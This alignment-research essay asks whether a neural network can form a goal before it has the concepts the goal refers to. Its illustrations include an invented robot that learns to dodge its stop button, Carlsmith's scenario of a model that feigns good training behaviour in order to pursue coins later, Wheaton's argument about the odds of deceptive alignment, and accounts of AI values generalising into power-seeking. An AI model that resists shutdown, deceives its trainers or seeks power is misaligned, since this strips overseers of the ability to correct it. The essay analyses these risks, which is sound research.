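# Whether a learned goal can form before the concepts it refers to

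## What it means for a network to have a goal about something

During training, a neural network picks up both information about the world and tendencies to act in certain ways. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about whether the tendencies can come before the information, so that a network could have a goal about money, human supervisors or its own off switch before anything inside it represents those things. A good part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "a goal about", which people use in at least three ways.

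### Training, world models and proxies

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose a training objective, which is whatever the training process scores, and run a procedure that sets the parameters automatically. The procedure tries the network on some data, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the score, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In symbols, each step is θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, J for the score and η for a small step size. The gradient, ∇J, measures only how small changes in the parameters affect the score, so training reinforces behavior that scores well regardless of why the network produces it.

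One product of this process is a world model, the information inside a network that lets it predict what the world does, including in response to the network's own actions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), this model need not copy the world in full detail, only capture enough for useful prediction and control. Accurate predictions alone do not prove that a network has a world model, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore propose a criterion based on what happens inside the network.

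Li and colleagues illustrate their criterion for a learned model with a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into an image (α), and the first layers of the network turn the image into internal activity (f₁). Suppose some simple function g can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from that activity, and the result matches the position one would get by simplifying the real room directly (φ). Then φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, and the network contains a model of the room. Researchers call a function like g a probe. Li and colleagues count the model as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the position directly from the camera image. The criterion covers the state of the world but not how the world responds to action.

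A concept is an internal representation that tracks one kind of thing and that other computations in the network can use. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed, though nobody had trained it to do so. Later work questioned how much the network's predictions depended on that neuron, so even in this textbook case there is some doubt about whether the network used what it tracked. A network's ontology is the whole set of concepts with which it represents the world at a given time. Ontologies change during training, and a goal stated in the old concepts then needs some translation into the new ones.

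A network can do well on its training objective and still learn the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may head for the red objects. Redness is then a proxy, something simpler that correlated with the objective during training and that the network pursues instead. Sometimes a learner has little alternative to pursuing a proxy. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but early humans could not have inferred from what they saw or heard that DNA exists, and they ended up caring about food and mating.

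A goal is an internal criterion that a network uses to select actions for the outcomes they lead to. This definition excludes many things that look purposeful, such as Hubinger and colleagues' example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do it. It also excludes habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as states that combine with new knowledge to change behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that it helps. Psychologists test for this property with reward devaluation. They let a rat learn the way to water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops visiting the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, it was probably acting out of habit.

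### Three readings of "a goal about X"

The ambiguity is easier to see in an invented example, a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. During training, its engineers give it points for every minute that a green charge light, visible to its camera, stays on. The light goes out when the battery runs low. In the first weeks, the network represents little beyond corridors, obstacles, the light and the charging dock, and the robot drives to the dock when the light flickers. Months later, after much broader training, the network also has concepts of stored energy, the power supply behind the dock, and resources in general, meaning things that help with almost any project.

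The robot also has a stop button on its side. When someone presses it, the robot halts where it is, the battery drains, the light goes out and the points stop. So the robot learns early to swerve when a hand comes near the button. At that stage it has no concept of human oversight, the idea that people have the authority to check and correct what it does.

On a behavioural reading, a network has a goal about X if its behaviour tends to promote X. On this reading, the robot had a goal about stored energy in its first weeks, because it kept its battery charged. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a formal version, in which a system is goal-directed toward some quantity to the extent that the hypothesis "it is maximising that quantity" predicts its behaviour well.

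The same behaviour supports too many hypotheses about the goal. The robot's trips to the dock also raise the building's electricity bill and increase the time it spends near the dock. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze is after cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. In a stricter example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight do exactly the same thing in training. A behavioural test for a goal is therefore easy to pass, and passing it gives little help with the prediction that matters, which is what the robot will do when the light and the charge no longer occur together.

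On a stricter, representational reading, a network has a goal about X only if it computes its choices from an internal representation of X. The robot therefore had no goal about stored energy in the first weeks, because it had no representation of stored energy. It may still lack such a goal months later, since it could acquire an excellent concept of stored energy, use it to predict how long a battery will last, and continue to steer by the light. Under this reading, the concept is necessary, but the part of the network that selects actions must also use it.

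*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the right general kind. The researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate mazes drawn in text toward a goal square. Using probes on its internal activity, they recovered a coarse map that included the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly fitted the map. They examined internal activity because behaviour alone can mislead. A system may have a goal but lack the skill to achieve it, or it may behave well because doing so serves a different goal. The model's behaviour was also hard to interpret when the researchers left a useless key in a maze without a door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. This could reflect a goal of collecting keys, but a learned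 association between keys and progress would explain it just as well.

The experiment is a limited model for the robot because the researchers stated the goal in the prompt rather than looking for one that training had built in. A probe also shows only that information is present. To show that the choices depend on that information, an experimenter has to alter the representation and see whether the action changes, which is why Li and colleagues treat such interventions as an important check.

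Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic about finding goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. That conclusion seems too strong for this test, because raw parameters are about the hardest place to look. Arghal and colleagues instead read the activity of a single network while it worked.

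On another, descriptive reading, the network computes its choices from a description that X turns out to fit. Rajcic and Søgaard give the examples of a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star, which is in fact Venus. They hold that the environment partly determines what a goal is about. If the robot selects actions by the criterion "whatever keeps that light on", stored energy fits the description, and the robot was pursuing stored energy in its first weeks much as the astronaut was heading for Venus.

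What the robot's goal refers to depends on the description it uses. Suppose someone tapes a permanently green bulb over the charge light. If the robot's criterion is a green glow in one corner of the camera image, the bulb satisfies it, and the robot will keep rolling until the battery dies. The glow used to track stored energy only because of how the light was wired. If the criterion is closer to "whatever that light indicates", the bulb doesn't satisfy it, and a robot clever enough to detect the fake will look for the real charge. This second criterion is a role-defined goal, meaning that a description picks out the object and later learning fills in what the object is. "Whatever the grader rewards" is another example. Even a role-defined goal needs some concepts at the start, in this case those of the light and of one thing indicating another.

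The stop button is a different case. Behaviourally, the robot's swerving reduces human oversight from the first week. Representationally, the robot has no goal about oversight, because it has no concept of oversight. On the descriptive reading, the first question is whether the swerve serves any criterion, and the devaluation test helps answer it. The engineers could disconnect the button and let the robot experience a few harmless presses. If it keeps swerving, the swerve is a habit, and there is no description for oversight to fit. If it stops, it was selecting for some outcome, perhaps staying in motion. But locked doors also fit the description "what stops me moving", and plenty of human oversight does not.

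### Two senses of "dormant"

Whether a goal or its concepts form first matters for safety because resources and freedom from interference are useful for many ends. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, lists proxies among the goals that training might produce, and treats knowledge, power and resources as a special case because they are intermediate goals that are useful in a wide range of settings. If a network can form such a goal early, and the goal is misaligned, it might be in place well before anyone can see it affect the network's behavior.

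Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the best-known version of the story. A model in training learns to collect gold coins and forms the goal of getting gold coins over all time. It does not yet have situational awareness, meaning it does not understand that it is a model in training, and the unlimited goal earns the same reward as a limited one would. Once it understands this, it works out that it will get the most coins by performing well until training ends and then pursuing coins without constraint. Carlsmith suggests that developers can test for the unlimited goal before the model understands its situation, by offering it the chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and can train it not to accept. Afterwards, the model might refuse the trade for strategic reasons, which would make the test much less useful.

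Whether such a goal can lie dormant depends on what "dormant" means. In one sense, a goal is dormant if its content is present but the capability is absent. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. Its world model wrongly represents cleaning as destroying dirt, so it cleans and scores well. Once that error is corrected, the robot stops cleaning, although its goal has not changed. The delivery robot would have a dormant goal in this sense if it already selected actions for stored energy but its world model did not include the building's backup generator.

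"Dormant" can also describe a disposition that is present while its content is absent. The robot's swerve away from the stop button is an example. The robot swerves months before it has a concept of oversight, so it has no hostility to oversight at that point. Whether the concept ever becomes connected to the swerve depends on the training.

These cases call for different predictions. New knowledge alone changes what the stuff-minimising robot does, as one would expect from what Abel and Ho describe as the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. The delivery robot could learn all about oversight and still only swerve away from hands. Before it did something like delete the logs its supervisors read, some process would have to extend its reaction from hands and buttons to the concept of oversight. An inspector with good enough probes could in principle discover the stuff-minimising goal on the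 first day. In the delivery robot, the same inspector would find only a reaction to hands and would have to predict how it might develop.

Carlsmith's coin collector is hard to place on either side of this line. It has the concept of coins from the start, but it is less clear that it has the concept of "over all time." Carlsmith suggests that goals may lack a time limit by default, because training one in takes extra work. He also doubts that an early model would measure time by the calendar, and thinks it might more naturally use steps in a simulation. If a network has no concept of next year, it is unclear whether a goal with no stated end is about next year.

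The coin story is also more plausible if goal-directedness is what Carlsmith calls "clean", meaning that a network has something like a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. A finished goal could then sit in the slot while the engine was still developing. Goal-directedness is "messy" when it emerges from a tangle of local heuristics and impulses, with no sharp boundary between what the network aims at and what it knows how to do. It is harder to say that a messier network already had a goal before it learned how to pursue it. Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle and thinks that AI systems of roughly human ability will plausibly stay messy to some extent.

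There are four views of what happens early in training. The first is that concepts must come first, so a network cannot have a goal about resources or oversight until it represents them. The second is that networks start with crude goals, such as goals about green lights, and what these goals apply to changes as the network reinterprets them using better concepts. The third, the role-based view, is that a goal can pick out its object by description from the start, and later learning only identifies that object. The fourth is that early networks have no definite goals. They have only reactions, like a frog's snapping at dark specks, and no single description of a target fits those reactions best.

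## The view that the concept must come first

The idea that a goal cannot form before its concept is much older than neural networks. Medieval philosophers expressed it in the maxim *nil volitum nisi praecognitum*, which means that nobody can will what they do not already know. In *History of Medieval Philosophy*, the historian De Wulf presents it as a law of all desire, from an animal's appetite for food to a person's choice of an abstract good.

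Thomas Aquinas used the principle to stop a regress. If the will had to set the intellect to work, each act of understanding would need an earlier act of will, which would need an earlier act of understanding, and so on. In New Advent's English translation, *Question 82. The will*, he answers that the chain starts with the intellect, because every movement of the will needs a prior apprehension but an apprehension does not need a prior act of will. Thirteenth-century philosophers disagreed about whether intellect or will ranks higher, but according to De Wulf both camps accepted the principle.

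The scholastics also recognised a "sensible" appetite, which aims at a concrete object that the senses present. The delivery robot's pursuit of its green charge light would fit this description well. So the maxim allows an early goal about a light, though it rules out one about stored energy or human oversight.

### What a network cannot tell apart

The modern version of the argument can be stated mathematically. Let f(s) be everything that the action-selecting part of a network receives when the world is in state s, and let π(a | f(s)) be the probability that the network takes action a. If f(s) = f(t) for two states s and t, then π(a | f(s)) = π(a | f(t)) for every action a, because the action-selecting part receives the same input in both states. The network therefore cannot favour s over t on the basis of a difference that f leaves out.

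Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some policy based on a description f of the world treats two states differently if and only if f separates them. They also prove that when one description allows a strictly better policy than another, the better description must separate some pair of states that the worse one merges. *Bad Habits* (2023) uses the term "state aliasing" for a problem that can arise when a learned representation contains too little information.

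Suppose the office has two charging docks that both show a green light, but a fault leaves one without current. If the robot sees only the lights, it cannot tell which dock works, so it cannot prefer a dock for that reason. Similarly, if a supervisor reaching for the stop button and a cleaner reaching out to dust the robot produce the same features, the robot must swerve from both in the same way. Even if the swerve frustrates the supervisor, it cannot be a response to supervision.

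Two qualifications matter. One is that f has to include memory. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which two merged states look identical but follow from different earlier actions, so an agent that remembered what it had just done could tell them apart. The other is that the argument concerns information, and a concept is more than information. If supervisors wear blue jackets and cleaners don't, the camera image already separates the two cases, and the robot could learn to swerve only from blue sleeves. It would then treat supervisors differently without any concept of oversight. The proof therefore sets a minimum, since a network with no information that bears on oversight cannot aim at it, but it leaves open how much structure a network needs beyond that. (*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a stronger requirement for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals.)

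### Why evolution did not make people want genetic fitness

People who hold this view often point to human evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but left them caring about food and mating. Hardly anyone tries to maximise their success at spreading genes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, even now that people understand it. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* argues that this is because ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so the genome had no "knob" that selection could turn up to make them care about it.

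There is now a similar result for language models. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, consider reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability, and let T be the average level of the trait. Then

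ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance measures selection, and the trait spreads if training raises the probability of outputs that have more of it. In a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait that did not affect the reward still increased when it tended to accompany good answers. If no answer displays the trait, s is zero everywhere. The covariance is therefore zero, and selection cannot make the trait more common.

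That supports the evolutionary argument, but only for the selection term. The other term, E[ω Δs], covers changes in how much of the trait a given output carries. It is zero for traits that can be measured from the output alone. It can be nonzero for a trait inside the network, such as the strength of an internal representation, because a training step can change the representation. A network can acquire a new concept, so the equation does not show that the concept must exist before training begins to build the goal.

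The evolutionary example has its own weakness, which a reader raised in the comments on the essay about the missing knob. Early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. That count would have been a much better guide to genetic fitness than the mix of comfort, status, curiosity and affection that actually motivates people, yet evolution did not make it anyone's overriding goal. The essay's author replied that having the concept is only one condition for the goal to form. People would also have had to use the concept in some of their plans, carry out those plans and do better as a result, and genes would have had to be able to adjust all of this. That seems right, but it means that having the concept is not enough.

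Social status gives the view more support. According to *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, people kept recognising and pursuing status as its markers changed to money or technical skill, perhaps because an intuitive concept of status was useful to their ancestors. But the concept of status and the desire for it could have evolved together, so the case doesn't show that the concept came first. Evolution may also be a poor guide to training. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that the environment keeps changing what it selects for, whereas engineers who train a picture classifier hold the criterion fixed.

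### Wheaton's argument from order

David Wheaton, writing as DavidW (2023), in *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment*, turned the view into a forecast about AI systems. Deceptive alignment is the scenario of Carlsmith's coin collector, which performs well in training in order to pursue its own goal afterwards. Wheaton argues that the scenario needs four "foundational properties":

- goal-directed behaviour, aimed at something in the outside world;
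- goals that extend beyond the current training episode, over a long period;
- a concept of the training goal, meaning what the developers are trying to instil, since a model cannot fake a goal it does not understand;
- situational awareness, including some grasp of how its present actions will affect later changes to its parameters.

The dangerous orders are those in which a model acquires a proxy goal, or long-term goals, before it understands the training goal. Wheaton expects the understanding to come first because of how developers build language models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers reward it for being useful only afterwards, in fine-tuning. Wheaton takes the training goal to be something like "follow the user's directions, within ethical limits". Text is full of people giving directions and arguing about right and wrong,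 so a model that predicts it well should already represent both directions and ethics before fine-tuning. Similarly, the network that predicted Amazon reviews came to track whether the reviewer was pleased.

He expects that pretraining will not supply the other properties. It scores each predicted word separately, so a model gains nothing by making a worse guess now for the sake of a better one later. Ordinary text also contains little about the model's own circumstances. Moreover, a long-term goal and situational awareness help a model to score well through deception only if it has both. If it has neither, a little more of one alone brings no benefit, so the gradient does not push towards either.

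Fine-tuning then starts from a model that understands the training goal but does not yet pursue much. According to Wheaton, the easiest change is to connect behaviour to the concept the model already has, because building and maintaining a separate proxy would be extra work for no gain. Developers will probably begin with short tasks, which are easier to train, and this leaves time to correct the goal before it becomes long-term. The concept can be imperfect. If the model's goal is its own flawed idea of what the developers want, it has no second idea to hide, and correcting its mistakes in training will tend to improve the idea it has. Kokotajlo disputes how much understanding is enough for this to work. Wheaton concludes that deceptive alignment has less than a 1% chance of arising by default in transformative AI.

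His argument does not cover reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions because it believes they will score well. It also applies only where developers have plenty of pretraining data, and he says robots may be different. The delivery robot learned to follow its light almost from scratch, so the argument offers no reassurance about systems like it.

One part of the proposed order seems doubtful even for language models. A reader pointed out that internet text also explains machine learning, so a model may learn the facts it needs for situational awareness at the same time as it learns about ethics. Wheaton agreed that the model would have the basic concepts, but said it would need further training to apply them to itself. That may be true, but the order would then depend on how soon a model learns to use what it knows, which can't be determined from the contents of the training text.

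### Predicting with a concept and choosing by it

The most serious objection is that even if the concept comes first, the goal need not follow. The part of a model that predicts what will happen might represent the training goal perfectly, while the model judges its plans by some other standard. The robot was in this position when it had an excellent concept of stored energy but still steered by the light. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that a language model's notion of kindness in conversation may differ from the one that drives it when it plays a kind character.

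Wheaton replies that training would correct the mismatch if it includes cases where the two standards lead to different actions, which he calls "differential adversarial examples". A model that approves plans by the wrong standard scores badly on these cases, and the gradient shifts the standard. He adds that the account of deceptive alignment assumes such cases exist, because a model whose proxy never conflicted with the training goal would have nothing to hide. Critics answer that even if some conflicts exist, developers may not be able to find enough of them to rule out every unwanted goal.

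The essay on prosaic approaches suggests that fine-tuning strengthens whatever processes inside the model produced the high-scoring output. If a concept of kindness produced a kind answer, training strengthens that concept's influence. But if a capable model with some unrelated aim worked out that a kind answer would be useful, training strengthens that reasoning instead, and the correction achieves very little. The reply therefore works best early, before the model can produce good answers as a means to some other aim.

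An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows a simpler way the correction can fail. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt that another person had suggested a certain answer. They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not the model agreed with the hint. When half of the hints were wrong, half of the training questions distinguished giving the correct answer from following the suggestion. After 100 updates, the model still followed almost every wrong hint in the test, probably because arithmetic is hard for so small a model, while copying a letter is easy and earned the reward half the time. A larger model might have done better, but in this case training included the right examples and still strengthened the signal that was easier to use.

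### A toy calculation with two weights

Some versions of the view go further, and hold that training cannot steer a network towards a concept that is not there yet. A toy calculation, invented for illustration, can test this claim. Let c be the strength of a concept, meaning how strongly some internal unit responds to the thing in question, and let w be the influence of that unit on the network's choices. The output is wc, the correct output is 1, and the loss, a penalty that training reduces, is

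L = ½(1 − wc)².

With a step size of 0.1, each training step changes the two weights by

Δw = 0.1 · c · (1 − wc) and Δc = 0.1 · w · (1 − wc).

Each weight's change is proportional to the size of the other. The starting point therefore makes a large difference:

| Starting point | First change in w | First change in c | Steps until the output passes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept without influence (w = 0, c = 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 15 |
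| A little of both (w = c = 0.1) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 34 |
| Influence without a concept (w = 1, c = 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Neither (w = c = 0) | 0 | 0 | never |

The top row is Wheaton's case. With the concept already in place, its influence at first grows about ten times as fast as it does from the weak start, and the network gets close to the right output in less than half as many steps. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the same pair of equations from a simplified network with one hidden layer. They also showed that pretraining without labels speeds up later learning when the data meet certain conditions, and found that MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, approximately meets them.

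A weak concept is not much of an obstacle, though. From w = c = 0.1, the two weights increase each other, slowly at first and then quickly. The output is only 0.15 after 15 steps, but it passes 0.9 after 19 more. Saxe and colleagues found the same long plateau followed by a rapid rise, and showed that the delay grows only logarithmically as the initial weights get smaller. In the toy model, starting both weights at 0.01 instead of 0.1 adds about 24 steps. So a goal and its concept can develop together, with neither clearly first.

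In the surprising case, a unit starts with influence but no concept. It already affects the network's choices strongly but does not yet respond to the relevant thing in the world. Training gives the unit this response as quickly as it gives influence to an existing concept. This is a counterexample to the claim that training cannot steer towards an absent concept, but not to the maxim, because with c = 0 the unit carries no information about the thing, and it would be odd to describe the network as pursuing it.

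More realistic networks show a similar effect. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the model in which the unit has many inputs, so training must determine both which combination of inputs it responds to and how strongly. When the unit's influence starts out much larger than its response, training determines the combination first. In networks with nonlinear units, they found that starting this way can speed up the learning of useful features and reduce the time a network needs to generalise on a modular arithmetic task. Linear networks, however, learned features rapidly only when their layers started in balance. A large weight in an output layer is also very different from what people ordinarily call a drive.

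Only the bottom row fits the claim exactly. If w and c are both zero, neither can change, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that training cannot start from zero in linear networks generally. But Saxe and colleagues describe this point as unstable, since a small nudge is enough to leave it, and engineers start networks from small random weights. Wheaton's argument about long-term goals and situational awareness has the same form. It treats the two properties as a product, so when both are absent, nothing pushes the network towards either. In the toy model, a trace of both would be enough to start growth. His argument therefore needs a further premise, which he supplies, that deception becomes worthwhile only once a goal reaches past the end of training, so slightly longer-term goals do not make it slightly worthwhile. If that is correct, the region without any push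 is wide, and small random weights will not carry a network out of it.

The toy model can also represent the dispute about predicting and choosing. With a proxy signal of strength p and influence v, the output becomes wc + vp. Suppose training has settled on the proxy, with vp = 1, while the network has a perfect but unused concept, with c = 1 and w = 0. The error is zero, so w does not change, however good the concept is. If the next example lacks the proxy signal but the correct output is still 1, the error is 1 and w rises by 0.1, as in the top row of the table. Wheaton's reply holds in this case, but only because the example separates the proxy from the correct output. It also depends on a strong concept, since with c = 0.1 the same example would raise w by only 0.01. This may be what happened with the arithmetic hints, where the small model probably had a weak grasp of the correct answer.

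The view holds for what a goal can refer to. A network that has no information bearing on oversight cannot act for or against oversight as such, so its early dispositions have to concern something cruder. The view is too strong as a claim about the order of training, because a concept can form along with the goal that uses it, or in response to an influence that was already there. But training builds only the concepts that improve the score. If the delivery robot loses points whenever any hand reaches the stop button, distinguishing supervisors from cleaners doesn't improve its score, and learning to swerve will never produce a concept of oversight. If only supervisors ever press the button, and swerving from cleaners wastes time, learning the difference does improve the score. Even then, the robot may only learn to swerve from people in blue jackets. Saxe and colleagues found that their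 networks learned the strongest correlations first, and jacket colour could easily be the strongest correlate of supervision early in training.

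## The view that crude goals come first and are reinterpreted later

People who hold this view mostly accept that a network cannot steer by something it has no information about. They want to know what happens to its early habits and goals once it learns new concepts. If the delivery robot learns to swerve from blue sleeves and later acquires a concept of supervision, the old habit might attach to the new concept, give way to it, or stay as it was. Four accounts by AI alignment researchers describe how habits or narrow goals about simple features could later develop into a broad goal, such as one about resources. The accounts differ on what causes this change.

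### From a reflex to a goal about juice

The most detailed example, from Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's 2022 essay "The shard theory of human values", is about a baby. The essay tries to explain how a brain that starts with a few simple rewards ends up with adult values. According to the summary in *shard theory is it true for humans*, the baby learns that grabbing a juice pouch, moving around to find it and modelling where it might be all help it get juice.

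The baby starts with a built-in circuit that produces reward when it tastes sugar, and reward strengthens whatever computations were active just before. One day its hand closes on a juice pouch in front of it, and it drinks. After some repetition, it develops a reflex to grab when a pouch appears in view. A detector for a certain shape and colour would be enough for this reflex, without a concept of juice.

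Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and feel next. This gives the baby its first world model, in which a pouch still exists after the baby turns away. This knowledge doesn't yet affect the reflex, so nothing triggers the grab when no pouch is in view.

Then the baby happens to turn around while a pouch is behind it, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens both the turn and the grab, and the baby turned while its world model represented juice as being behind it. After enough of these episodes, the baby turns around because its world model places juice behind it. This step is important to the question of order because the trigger is now a representation of juice rather than an image of a pouch.

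The last stage is planning. The brain can already predict the results of its movements, so it can make a movement because it will probably bring a pouch into view. Doing this earns reward and becomes more common. Eventually the computations about juice make the brain more likely to choose any plan that its world model predicts will end in juice. Pope and Turner call this "bidding", and they call a set of computations strengthened by similar rewards a "shard". A baby at this stage could crawl around an unfamiliar chair to reach the pouch. It would probably also pass the devaluation test, and stop visiting a shelf once it learned the juice had moved.

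The baby's first reflex was a disposition without the later content, and each extension of it needed its own rewards. At no point in this sequence was there a finished goal about juice that the baby merely lacked the ability to act on. If the baby had never turned around at the right moment, it might have gone on grabbing only at what it could see.

Pope and Turner think the starting signal has to be crude. Genes could hardly make a baby want juice directly, because the concept of juice forms during the baby's life, and not in a predictable place in its brain. Sugar on the tongue is simple enough for genes to specify in advance. Genes clearly affect values somehow, since even political attitudes are partly heritable, but they might do this by changing how some part of the brain learns.

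The theory may extend to AI systems, since developers often train them by reinforcement too. It fits the delivery robot well but language models less well, because pretraining gives them a world model before any rewards can build reflexes, as in Wheaton's ordering argument.

### A search procedure with nothing suitable to aim at

Pope and Turner's account needs a reward for each step, while Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) leaves much more to the agent's own reasoning. It begins with an agent that already has a good world model and a collection of heuristics, each of which takes one part of the world model as input and outputs a recommended action. Together the heuristics earn a fair share of the possible reward, say half. But the environment is too complicated for fixed rules, so training also builds a general search procedure. This procedure takes the world model and a problem,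 stated as target values for some variables, and finds the actions that bring those variables as close as possible to their targets.

The search now needs problems to solve. The obvious one, maximising whatever training rewards, may be unavailable, because the search can only work on variables in the world model and the rewarded quantity may not be among them. So far this agrees with the view that the concept must come first, but Ruthenis also argues that training would not aim the search at the rewarded quantity even if the world model contained it. The heuristics hold practical knowledge that the world model lacks, so a search that bypassed them would score worse. Specifying the rewarded quantity precisely might also take many training steps, and until then the search would contribute nothing. Since training makes only changes that help immediately, the search needs an interim target.

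The heuristics give the search problems to solve, so in effect the search makes the agent better at what it was already doing. For example, a heuristic that used to check a few likely hiding places for predators can now give the search the more general problem of finding where a predator could hide. Heuristics can also keep the search away from certain plans, as fear does, or override its answer, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat.

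After that, the agent applies the search to itself. It can't read its heuristics directly, because training never gave them a common format, but it can notice when they fire and imagine situations to see how they would respond. Ruthenis gives the example of a camper in a forest at night who becomes alert at crunching sounds without knowing why. The camper works out that the reaction protects against ambush. Avoiding ambush is now an explicit goal, and the camper can pursue it in new ways, such as watching for movement in the grass or not camping beside a noisy waterfall. The camper can then apply the same reasoning to the new goal and notice that avoiding ambush and running from hopeless fights both look like ways to avoid death.

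When an agent reinterprets a heuristic as a goal, the goal is about whatever the heuristic reliably controls, which may be several steps away from the reward. A heuristic for playing chess looks like a goal of winning at chess, regardless of why chess was rewarded in training.

Ruthenis calls the merging of such goals "value compilation". In one example, a man who grew up rich likes expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he concludes that he really values objects that signal high status, and he would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. The merged goal has replaced the ones it came from. If a merged goal turns out to refer to nothing, the agent can go back to the older goals and combine them differently. For example, someone who loses their faith might decide they cared about God because they wanted a higher purpose or a community, and look for these elsewhere.

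The result can depend on the order of events. Suppose someone enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but panics when a real one is near. If they live where spiders are rare, they may conclude that they like spiders, and revise this only slightly after moving somewhere with many. If they had lived among spiders from the start, they might have decided they liked them much less.

On this model, the delivery robot's early habit could lead to a goal about oversight, but it may not. A robot with general search might notice that it seeks the dock, avoids hands near its button and dislikes locked doors. It could conclude that it values staying in motion, keeping its light on, or freedom from interference. The swerve doesn't determine which of these it should choose.

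In comments on *Value Formation*, Turner doubted that the heuristics would lose control to the search. He thinks search probably develops from machinery that the heuristics share and remains a tool for them. He also asked why a shard that valued humans would support plans in which people die. Ruthenis replied that the search would act on its own interpretation of the shards' goals and could override a shard's opposition to a plan. An AI might dismiss its concern for humans much as a camper who knows that a forest has no predators ignores their alarm at crunching sounds.

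The analogy is only partly convincing. The camper ignores the alarm because of a fact about this forest, and still wants what the alarm was for. The AI would need some reason to think that its concern for humans had been for something else all along. The model also doesn't clearly separate goals from skills. An ability to fold blankets is a heuristic too, and Ruthenis accepts that it would count as a goal, though a very weak one.

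### Old values as special cases of new ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a simpler account of a similar process in *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023). He defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader values. By "values" he means concepts that the agent finds desirable in themselves. He compares this to the history of science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A human example is a childhood desire to win games that grows into a desire for large-scale achievement.

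According to Ngo, an AI system will probably first learn values close to the strategies that earned reward in training. Some of these will be welcome, such as obedience and honesty. Others may include curiosity, getting access to more tools, stockpiling resources or appearing trustworthy. The system could later reinterpret curiosity, tool access and stockpiling as cases of gaining power over the world, and obedience and human morality as cases of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. Ngo worries that this process, which can go well or badly, is hard to predict or detect.

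In Ngo's account, a pressure towards simpler values competes with what he calls conservatism, a pressure to keep the values the agent already has. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and engineers often strengthen this tendency with weight decay, a method that keeps parameters small. Ngo compares the process to grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data suddenly starts to do well on new data after much more training. Existing values also tend to persist because each training step changes a network only slightly. But the agent might help reshape its values by reasoning about how they fit together, and training could then build its conclusions into the parameters.

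Whether a value is simple depends on the agent's concepts. As Ngo points out, it would be strange to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Similarly, power over the world can be a simple value only for an agent that already represents power. Ngo's view and the view that the concept must come first therefore both predict that broad goals form only after the concepts they refer to. They differ on whether the agent had anything worth calling a goal before then.

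The same pressure towards simplicity can narrow a value. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. A goal of acquiring money would earn just as much reward, and if it is simpler to represent, it may replace the broader goal. Ngo calls this value concretization.

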